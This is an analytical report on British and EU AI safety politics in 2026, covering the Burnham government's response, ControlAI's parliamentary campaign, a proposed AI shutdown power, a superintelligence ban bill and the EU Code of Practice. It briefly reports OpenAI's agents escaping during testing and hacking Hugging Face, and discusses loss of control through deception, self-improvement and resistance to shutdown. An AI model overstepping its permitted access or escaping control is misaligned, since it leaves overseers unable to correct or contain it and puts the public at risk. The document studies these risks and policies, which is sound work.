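In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which made that gap harder to ignore. Andy Burnham had just become prime minister, and he gave his minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend Cabinet. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what developers had to report after such an incident, how confident the government was in their testing, and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

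On 7 September the government made a written statement to the Commons (HCWS314) on incidents involving AI agents. Ministers use written statements to put information or a position on the parliamentary record without a debate or vote. The statement shows that the government thought the incidents deserved Parliament's attention, but written statements cannot impose duties on AI companies.

Onwurah's letter also raised a conflict of interest. Clifford, who had advised two prime ministers on AI, had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic, one of the companies the promised law was supposed to bind. He remained chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah asked how the government would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

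Later that month Burnham told the United Nations that the AI companies were a "multiplier of risk" and that Britain could be an honest broker between countries with competing interests. Narayan was more sceptical. In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, Ahmed (2026) asked him at the Labour conference about the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said the government had to take such warnings seriously, and called testing "good but clearly insufficient". But he was much more focused on cyberattacks, and thought the "logical loops" needed to turn the risks into an existential question were "quite significant and severe".

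A few days later, Narayan said he wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism" and thought there was too much doomerism in Westminster (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

### The letter and the "dangerous tipping point"

In late November a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions cut off online services for pensions, disability benefits and universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Burnham phoned Amodei and Hassabis that Saturday. The next day he received a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), and on Monday 30 November he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister a few times a year. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, asked most directly about loss of control and published the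 exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

The institute's main argument concerned recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go, but they believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and saw "no reliable evidence" that these methods would be good enough for much more capable systems.

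De Zoete and Burnikell argued against waiting for more certainty because clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self 2026, *Burnham*). If they are right, a government that waits for proof will get it too late to use it. But this argument would apply to almost any danger that arrives suddenly, so it cannot by itself show how likely this one is. Its strength depends on the evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, and AI companies hold much of that evidence. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's findings.

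Burnham was less guarded than his advisers. He read their statements of uncertainty to the committee, but also said that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and, at another point, that "we're at the tipping point". The institute had written only that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham also wanted to avoid a sense "that all is doom", and said AI could change society for the better, briefly mentioning health research and productivity.

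He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

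Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, after the Miami summit. He wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when he hosts them in November 2027.

Burnham told the MPs that the independent experts in the third guardrail might work inside the companies. Amodei, whom he had questioned two days earlier, proposed the same thing in a plan for American legislation published that day. Burnham was open about the companies' influence, and said that even people in the AI labs had told him "that intervention is needed". Their advice is either valuable evidence, because the companies know their models best, or the start of the regulatory capture that Sacks complained about in Washington. Independent checks would help to show which, provided that the companies do not choose who carries them out.

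The cyberattack made Burnham's warning urgent, but it is weak evidence that a model is close to escaping human control, because attacks of this kind are mostly people misusing AI. While the investigation was still going on, he said that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from people looking harder for signs of AI.

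### Narayan on human extinction

On 2 December Narayan, who had complained of doomerism two months earlier, "suggested" he was worried about the possibility of human extinction, according to Lynch's (2026) Press Association report, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. *Ai Apocalypse* (Powell, 2026) quotes him telling Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried", but it seems to retell a newspaper column, so Lynch's more cautious account is safer.

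Narayan may have changed his mind, since the institute's letter and the attack on the pensions department both came after his remarks in September. Or he may have held the same view throughout. The word "worried" does not show how likely he thinks extinction is, a problem it shares with the poll questions that Rethink Priorities criticised. It had also become easier to express worry once the prime minister had done so.

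Narayan's advice to the public was much more modest. He told the BBC that he had two bank accounts and that others should consider opening a second in case a cyberattack locked them out of the first (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). He added that British banks were among the best protected institutions in the world. A second account is a sensible precaution against a week-long failure of a bank's computers, but it offers no protection against extinction.

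### Words and commitments

The government's firmest commitments also concern cyberattacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services such as energy, water and health report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. After the attack on the pensions department, ministers promised to amend the bill to make the government review whether its own services should come under it. The last Spending Review had provided £200 million, and the Budget added £500 million to test frontier models, pay for cyber defences that use AI, and make councils, hospitals and schools safer from attack. The Prime Minister's Office gave no separate figure for the testing, the part most relevant to loss of control.

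The table sets Burnham's four guardrails beside what the government had undertaken to do about each by early December.

| Guardrail | What the government undertook to do | New legal duty for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | Publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit | No |
| Developers are open about risks and incidents | Ask companies to be transparent | No |
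| Independent experts check | Offer companies the institute's help in evaluating models | No |
| AI serves good ends | Spend more on testing and cyber defence | No |

The approach in the right-hand column is similar to Sunak's, which also relied on voluntary testing and an international declaration. Burnham's proposals are more demanding than the Bletchley Declaration because they describe what developers should do. They would matter a great deal if the G20 turned them into obligations. But a compact needs the agreement of the United States, and Ahmed reported that the White House had told G20 members to avoid new global rules. Burnham seemed aware of this when he borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump.

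The timetable is hard to reconcile with the warning. If clear evidence of runaway progress may arrive only after it has begun, an agreement almost a year away could easily be too late. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought the dates could also shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office. In Burnham's defence, no prime minister can write an international agreement in a few weeks, and he has put some of his own authority behind the issue by naming the compact and agreeing to chair the committee. Other governments and British MPs can hold him to both.

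He could have brought in a domestic bill much sooner. Labour had a majority in the Commons and had promised binding rules two years before. Some MPs, including Labour's Alex Sobel, were by then pressing for a law.

### Regulation at the point of use

The official reason for having no such law is that Britain already regulates AI where people use it. In a written answer on 28 September, the Foreign Office minister Lord Wood described a "context-based" approach, in which existing regulators are responsible for most AI systems. He was replying to Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, who had asked what talks the government was holding about the dangers of superintelligence. Wood said AI brought "serious risks" but did not mention superintelligence.

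There is a good case for this approach, because the same model can read a hospital scan, assess a loan application and write a birthday poem, and the danger is very different in each case. The medicines regulator knows the harm a missed tumour can do, and the financial regulator knows how lenders discriminate. A single AI regulator would have to learn all this from scratch. Rules for each use also put less of a burden on small companies with harmless products, which matters to a government that wants growth. The Commons business committee, which Byrne chairs, quotes an estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. At the top of that range, the economy would be up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

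The same committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, nevertheless wants legislation. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, it argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and found ten gaps in British rules (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). Developers have no legal duty to let the institute see a model before release, to show that the model is safe or to report incidents, and ministers have no power to stop a dangerous model. The institute "is not a regulator", and nobody can make a company act when it disagrees with the institute about a risk.

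The Hugging Face hack shows why point-of-use rules cannot fill these gaps. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them. No hospital or bank was using them, so there was no point of use, and no British regulator was responsible for preventing the hack. Recursive self-improvement would also happen inside a company, before any customer saw the product. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and alter the model, and no regulator can recall it.

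The government's best answer is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the committee itself acknowledged. Parliament could bar a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not stop the company from training one in California and using it there. If the greatest danger comes from models used inside the companies, an international agreement would do more than a British law. This supports working for the Manchester Compact, but it is a poor reason to have no law. Britain could make early access and incident reports a condition of selling AI to its citizens, as countries often do with foreign medicines, and would then know more about the models it is worried about. A company might respond by withholding its best models from Britain, and the decision to legislate should depend more on how likely that is than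 on the merits of regulating AI at the point of use.

The committee wanted rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It thought none of these would be enough alone.

### Whether ministers followed the public

British voters supported strict rules well before their government returned to the subject. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Eighty-seven percent wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% wanted to ban the development of AI smarter than people. Sixty-three percent wanted to ban systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful. The institute wrote to Burnham about this danger nearly two years later. Only 9% of those polled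 trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

Researchers without ControlAI's interest in the outcome found similar attitudes. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in March 2025, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a harmful AI product. These answers measure support for policy, and respondents may have been thinking of fraud or medical mistakes rather than catastrophic risk.

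AI did far worse when pollsters asked about priorities. The Ipsos Issues Index asks Britons each month to name the most important issues facing the country, without giving them a list. In 2025 immigration, the economy and the health service led the index, with AI far behind. YouGov's regular question on the same subject lets people choose up to three issues from a list, which did not include AI that year. Britain therefore resembled the United States, with wide support for strict rules on AI but little priority given to the issue.

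The timing of the government's decisions does not suggest that ministers were following public opinion. Sunak took up the issue after meeting company heads, at a time when voters cared most about prices and hospitals. Starmer shifted his focus to growth in the same month that YouGov found large majorities for safety laws. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that his own intervention had come from the institute, other leaders and his conversations with the companies, and did not mention voters.

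Public opinion probably mattered in a more limited way, by making it politically safe to give a warning. A prime minister who calls for human control of AI is unlikely to offend many people, but few voters will punish one who then does nothing. This helps explain how Labour could leave a manifesto promise unfulfilled for more than two years even though most of the public agreed with it.

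## How British parliamentarians were won over across parties

While ministers let Labour's promise of an AI law lapse, a small campaign group called ControlAI was trying to persuade members of Parliament one at a time. The group, which commissioned the YouGov poll of January 2025, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. ControlAI started contacting British politicians at the end of 2024, with about three staff on the task and no contacts in Parliament.

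By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with limited resources. The assessment concluded that ControlAI deserved more funding. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They took their campaign data from ControlAI and let it comment on their draft. They declared this conflict of interest and asked readers to criticise their figures.

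### From cold email to signature

ControlAI's campaign has five steps. Staff first write to politicians who do not know them. If a politician agrees to meet, in person or online, a staff member explains the risk of extinction and then asks for a signature. ControlAI next encourages signatories to speak out in public, and finally to use their position in Parliament, for example by securing a debate or proposing a law.

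In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an article for the defence think tank RUSI, the former Labour defence secretary Lord Browne compared superintelligence with nuclear war, the danger he had feared most in government. He argued that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down.

ControlAI held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and about 48.5% of those who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. This rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting had properly begun. If all 160 meetings had been with different uncommitted politicians, the rate would give about 78 signatures, so perhaps a third of the 125 signatories did not need a briefing. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails as constituents, which produced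 an estimated five to ten signatures.

Politicians who agree to discuss superintelligence with a group they have never heard of are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore the email, so half of Parliament would not necessarily sign if ControlAI briefed everyone, even though the current rate is nearly one in two. ControlAI wrote to all lawmakers, and lgonza estimates that about 8.9% of them signed. That figure seems to divide all 125 signatories by the membership of the two Houses at Westminster alone. Including members of the devolved legislatures in the total gives about 7%.

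### Why lawmakers hesitate

ControlAI attributes lawmakers' inaction mostly to ignorance. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wrote that staff often met lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence and who left the meeting as supporters. Miotti thinks most decision-makers are also unaware of these risks, and that people without real conviction will not accept the sacrifices needed to prevent the danger.

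About half of the politicians the campaign set out to convert heard the arguments and still did not sign, so ignorance cannot explain their decision. Miotti does not give their reasons, but some likely ones came up when the House of Lords debated the subject in January 2026. Baroness Bennett, a Green, began from "some scepticism", said there was a great deal of hype, and cited experts who think that models trained on language will never reach human-level intelligence without something like a body. Other peers supported the campaign but said that they were not experts, or insisted that it was not "Luddite" to worry, which suggests that they were anxious about looking ignorant or backward. Career risk may be another reason. lgonza considers publicly backing specific legislation potentially risky for a politician's career, though a milder statement is less so.

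### What the signatories endorsed

The signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They welcome specialised AI for science, medicine and public services, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

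lgonza describes this as recognising the risk of extinction, which is a generous reading. Extinction appears only in a report of what other people have said, so a politician who privately doubted it could still sign. The warning that signatories give in their own name is about security. They do not ask for a ban, and the law they request is the one that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto. A Labour MP could therefore sign without departing from the party's own programme, while a Conservative could sign and embarrass the government for failing to carry it out.

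This careful wording probably helped attract a wide range of supporters. It also means that the support of 125 politicians does not show that they all fear extinction, let alone that they would all ban superintelligence.

### Supporters by party

In May 2026, ControlAI's public list had 120 different names: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved politicians. The list does not give party labels, so the table groups the MPs by the party for which they won their seats in 2024.

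| Party | MPs on the list | MPs elected in 2024 | Share of the party's MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The campaign had supporters in eight parties in the Commons, but very few in the two largest opposition parties. Only four of the 193 Conservatives and Liberal Democrats elected in 2024 were listed as supporters. The smaller left-leaning and nationalist parties were far more receptive, perhaps because a campaign can reach all their MPs in a few meetings.

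In the Lords, by contrast, about 17 of the 44 peers on the list were Conservatives, roughly twice the number from Labour. They included Viscount Camrose, who had been minister for AI under Rishi Sunak, and Baroness Evans, a former leader of the Lords. Peers don't face election and have little reason to fear their party's whips, who enforce discipline, so they can take up an unfamiliar cause with less political risk than MPs can.

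Ministers have to support government policy in public, so ControlAI could recruit only backbenchers from the governing party. Some of its Labour supporters were unusually willing to defy their leaders. Keir Starmer suspended four Labour MPs in July 2025 for repeated rebellions, and three of them (Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman and Rachael Maskell) are on ControlAI's list of supporters.

### Whether the campaign was unusually fast

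lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and called it one of the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. Two of the eight are little help in testing this claim. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 councillors in about two months, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but neither was recruiting members of Parliament.

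The table below covers the other six. For ControlAI, it counts only the 93 supporters at Westminster, because the other campaigns' figures are also for Westminster. The monthly rates are simple averages over the full length of each campaign.

| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Time taken | Supporters per month | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Signed a motion for a climate law |
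| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 1 year | 7.3 | Backed a referendum on the European Union |
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 5.8 | Signed the statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 1.4 | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK | 375 MPs and peers | 40 years | 0.8 | Joined parliamentary groups it helps to run |
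| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 | Affiliated to broad principles |

By this measure ControlAI was fast but did not set a record. About half of its 93 supporters were MPs, so it recruited about three MPs a month, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. The averages also favour young campaigns, since older ones such as Results UK, which has run for 40 years, have had more time to slow down. ControlAI may be slowing down too. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put its supporters at "more than 125".

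ControlAI's campaign was also not clearly more efficient than Zero Hour's. ControlAI had three staff working for 16 months, and gained about 1.9 Westminster supporters per staff-month. Zero Hour had only one or two people dealing with Parliament, and gained between 1.9 and 3.7 per staff-month. However, Zero Hour also had some 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs, whereas ControlAI relied mainly on its briefings.

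The better argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new to politicians. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, 61% public support and, within ten days, Boris Johnson's signature. When ControlAI started, according to lgonza, Ted Lieu of California was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Persuading 93 members of Parliament to sign anything about superintelligence was harder than persuading them to repeat a familiar position. But lgonza understates the starting point, since Rishi Sunak had already warned of losing control of AI and hosted the Bletchley summit.

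The Big Ask, a climate campaign, had made more progress than ControlAI at about the same stage. Eighteen months after the Big Ask launched, the government announced a climate bill, which became law two years later. ControlAI had signatures, debates and an amendment after about the same length of time.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first Lords debate on 8 January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He went well beyond the statement, asking the government to acknowledge the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban. He had read about the subject as a young man and had spoken on it in the Lords two years earlier, so ControlAI had not created his interest.

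Conservative, Labour, Green and independent peers took part in the debate. Many quoted the same warnings from company heads and Nobel laureates, and Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because colleagues had already used them. But they did not all have the same fear or favour the same policy. Baroness Kidron worried that Britain depended too heavily on American technology, and Baroness Foster talked about unregulated AI toys as well as superintelligence. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, wanted clear rules partly because uncertainty was bad for business.

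In the second debate, on 29 January, one speaker drew on the history of fertility treatment (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the 1980s Baroness Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos, well before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. The example counters the objection that Parliament cannot regulate a technology before it exists. It is less reassuring about enforcement, because a 14-day limit is far easier to define than superintelligence.

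Like ControlAI, PauseAI lobbied Parliament. It campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models, and the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked it (Parallel Parliament (2025)). None of these debates committed the government to anything.

### An emergency power to shut down AI

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment. Its co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Three of the eleven were not on ControlAI's list of supporters.

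Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed that ministers could order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it if three conditions held:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
2. An AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the problem, whether or not the system was acting on its own.
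3. The problem carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale harm to infrastructure, national security or human life.

Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and practise for emergencies. Ministers would have to report any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. An operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Every six months, ministers would also report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

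Most of the emergencies that would meet these conditions fall far short of human extinction. A criminal gang's use of AI to disable the electricity grid could qualify, which made it easier for MPs to support the amendment on ordinary security grounds. But NC12 covered only AI systems already available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It might not have covered a model that escaped during a company's private tests, as OpenAI's agents did that summer. A British minister also cannot switch off a data centre in another country.

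The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Labour MP Melanie Ward argued that people must be able to switch off dangerous AI systems and currently could not. The minister replied that the bill would already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when national security was at risk, and that such orders could "require an entity to cease using and isolate an AI model". Those powers would cover part of what Sobel wanted, but not the shutdown equipment, the emergency exercises or the regular reports on superintelligence.

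Sobel did not ask for a vote on NC12. MPs rejected all three other amendments they voted on that day, by margins of 84 to 178 votes, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. NC12 would very probably have lost too, and a heavy defeat might have made support for it look weaker than it was.

The decision also meant that Labour signatories did not have to choose between ControlAI's cause and their party. Signing a statement takes a minute and does not commit an MP to any particular clause of a law, but an MP who votes against the government can lose the chance of promotion or even membership of the parliamentary party. The People's Pledge faced such a test in October 2011, when 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum on Europe. Nobody knows how many of ControlAI's supporters would vote against their party.

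When the bill reached the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signatory, proposed a similar "kill switch", which he called a "vital safety net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Peers were still examining the bill in committee in early September, according to UK Parliament. It had not become law by the end of November.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

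On 8 September Sobel introduced a much more ambitious measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*). It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, restrict work that could lead to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Offenders could face large fines or prison, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

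Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, while Bernie Sanders's American bill defines it by comparison with human abilities. Sobel's definition covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can get around human authorities or make them ineffective. It would leave more room for AI that is very capable but controllable. However, it would be difficult to apply, because a regulator would have to judge whether a system could defeat the authorities before it had tried to.

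Sobel told the Commons that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the winning side in the Brexit referendum. Talk of sovereignty appeals to politicians who disagree about almost everything else, but they may want different things from it. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean both official recognition of the threat and serious investment in British AI. These aims are compatible only if Britain can build useful AI without helping to create the kind Sobel wants to ban.

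Private members' bills, which individual members introduce rather than ministers, rarely become law because the government controls most of Parliament's time. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them, and MPs who do well in an annual ballot get first claim on those days. Sobel had instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a short speech to introduce a bill but no guarantee of further debate. If time runs out, a single MP can usually stop such a bill by shouting "object". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that members often introduce these bills to draw attention to an issue. An earlier AI regulation bill in the Lords, which also lacked government backing, got no further than its first reading in March 2025 (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

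The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The Commons scheduled the bill's next debate, its second reading, for Friday 13 November. The bill had not become law by early December, and it has almost no chance of passing without government support.

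### The September letter

Three days after the refusal, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to change his mind, back Sobel's bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement through a "coalition of the willing". The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

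The letter is better evidence than the original statement of how many parliamentarians want to stop superintelligence, because it explicitly called for a ban. About 70 parliamentarians signed the letter, so at most about three-quarters of the statement's 93 signatories did. The proportion was probably lower, because at least one person who signed the letter, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, had not been on the May list. Some of those who signed only the statement may not have seen the letter in time.

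The letter was dated 11 September, the day before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement, announced in late November, partly met the letter's second request, but he still did not propose a ban. He credited others for his intervention, so the campaign's influence on him is hard to establish.

### Access to ministers

ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office as well as backbenchers, but AI companies met ministers far more often. In official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the meetings, or nearly five a week. Industry participants in its AI meetings outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and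 its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

This is not a like-for-like comparison, as lgonza acknowledges. The companies mainly met ministers, while ControlAI mainly met backbench MPs and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat signatory, told the Lords in June that briefings on AI seemed to come "from two directions", one of them the technology industry (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The companies may therefore have lobbied many of the same backbenchers. The official figures also leave out meetings with ministers' political advisers.

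A minister deciding whether to support Sobel's bill would have heard from many firms that wanted to build advanced AI, and hardly at all from the group that wrote the bill. More meetings do not necessarily mean more influence, since a minister might see a company about a new data centre, a hospital contract or the safety of its models. The industry also does not have a single position, and some companies were asking for rules by late 2026.

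## The European Union and France

The European Union already had a binding law on advanced AI while British MPs were still asking for one. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include people losing control of AI, though this was not the law's original purpose.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal followed the logic of product safety rules, so a company's duties depended on how people would use its system. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, lending and policing. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single intended use.

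ChatGPT made the gap obvious. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act asked for a world summit on "very powerful" AI. They found parts of that spring's open letter calling for a pause too alarmist, but agreed that AI needed much more political attention. Two months later, Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

### The dispute of late 2023

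France, Germany and Italy nearly kept binding rules for AI models out of the AI Act in November 2023, when negotiators for Parliament and the national governments were close to a deal. The three governments wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation", meaning codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Europe had few companies that could compete with OpenAI, including Mistral in Paris, then seven months old, and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Strict rules might have hurt these companies most. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it.

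Supporters of binding rules replied that a small business using someone else's model cannot fix the model's flaws, or even find most of them. If the law covered only uses, that business would bear the legal responsibility while the developer, which knew the model best, would bear very little. The three governments' approach also left out dangers that arise before release, as Britain's point-of-use rules did.

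The compromise of December 2023 split general-purpose models into two groups. All developers have to document their models and respect copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A modern AI chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 chips would take about a month to reach the threshold. At the time, probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had passed it, which made the compromise easier for France to accept.

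Macron was still unhappy with the deal, and a few days later he warned that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent".

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to cover large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. Both a pandemic and widespread discrimination could qualify. The Act does not mention extinction, but its introductory text, which guides interpretation without imposing duties, lists biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent".

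### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted it with comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists a model's deception, self-improvement and resistance to having its goals changed as possible causes.

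A developer that signs the chapter agrees to the following procedure:

1. It decides in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, using signs that it can measure, such as what a model is able to do.
2. It tests the model, normally with help from outside evaluators.
3. It holds the model back or adds safeguards if the risk is too high.
4. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and reports serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's computers, it has five days.

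The first step is the weakest because the company sets its own limits, though the AI Office can challenge them. Signing is also voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Few politicians had asked for the passage on loss of control. When several of Parliament's negotiators protested about a draft of the code in March 2025, they objected that it made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. The experts kept loss of control among the risks that must be assessed, and the code came out five months after European leaders had turned to investment. Loss of control therefore entered the EU's rules when it had little political salience. The 2023 compromise had set legal deadlines, which officials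 and experts continued to meet after the leaders' interest had faded.

### What European leaders said about extinction

That interest had peaked in September 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in her annual State of the Union speech and proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. But three months earlier the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, had told the BBC that the likelihood of extinction was "quite small" and that discrimination was a more pressing problem.

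In Parliament, interest in the subject came from a handful of specialists more than from any party group. The April 2023 letter had signatories from the centre-right, the liberals, the social democrats and the Greens. In September 2025 the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky signed an international call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The call listed engineered pandemics and the weakening of human control alongside disinformation and unemployment, so people could sign it without thinking extinction likely.

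### The Paris summit

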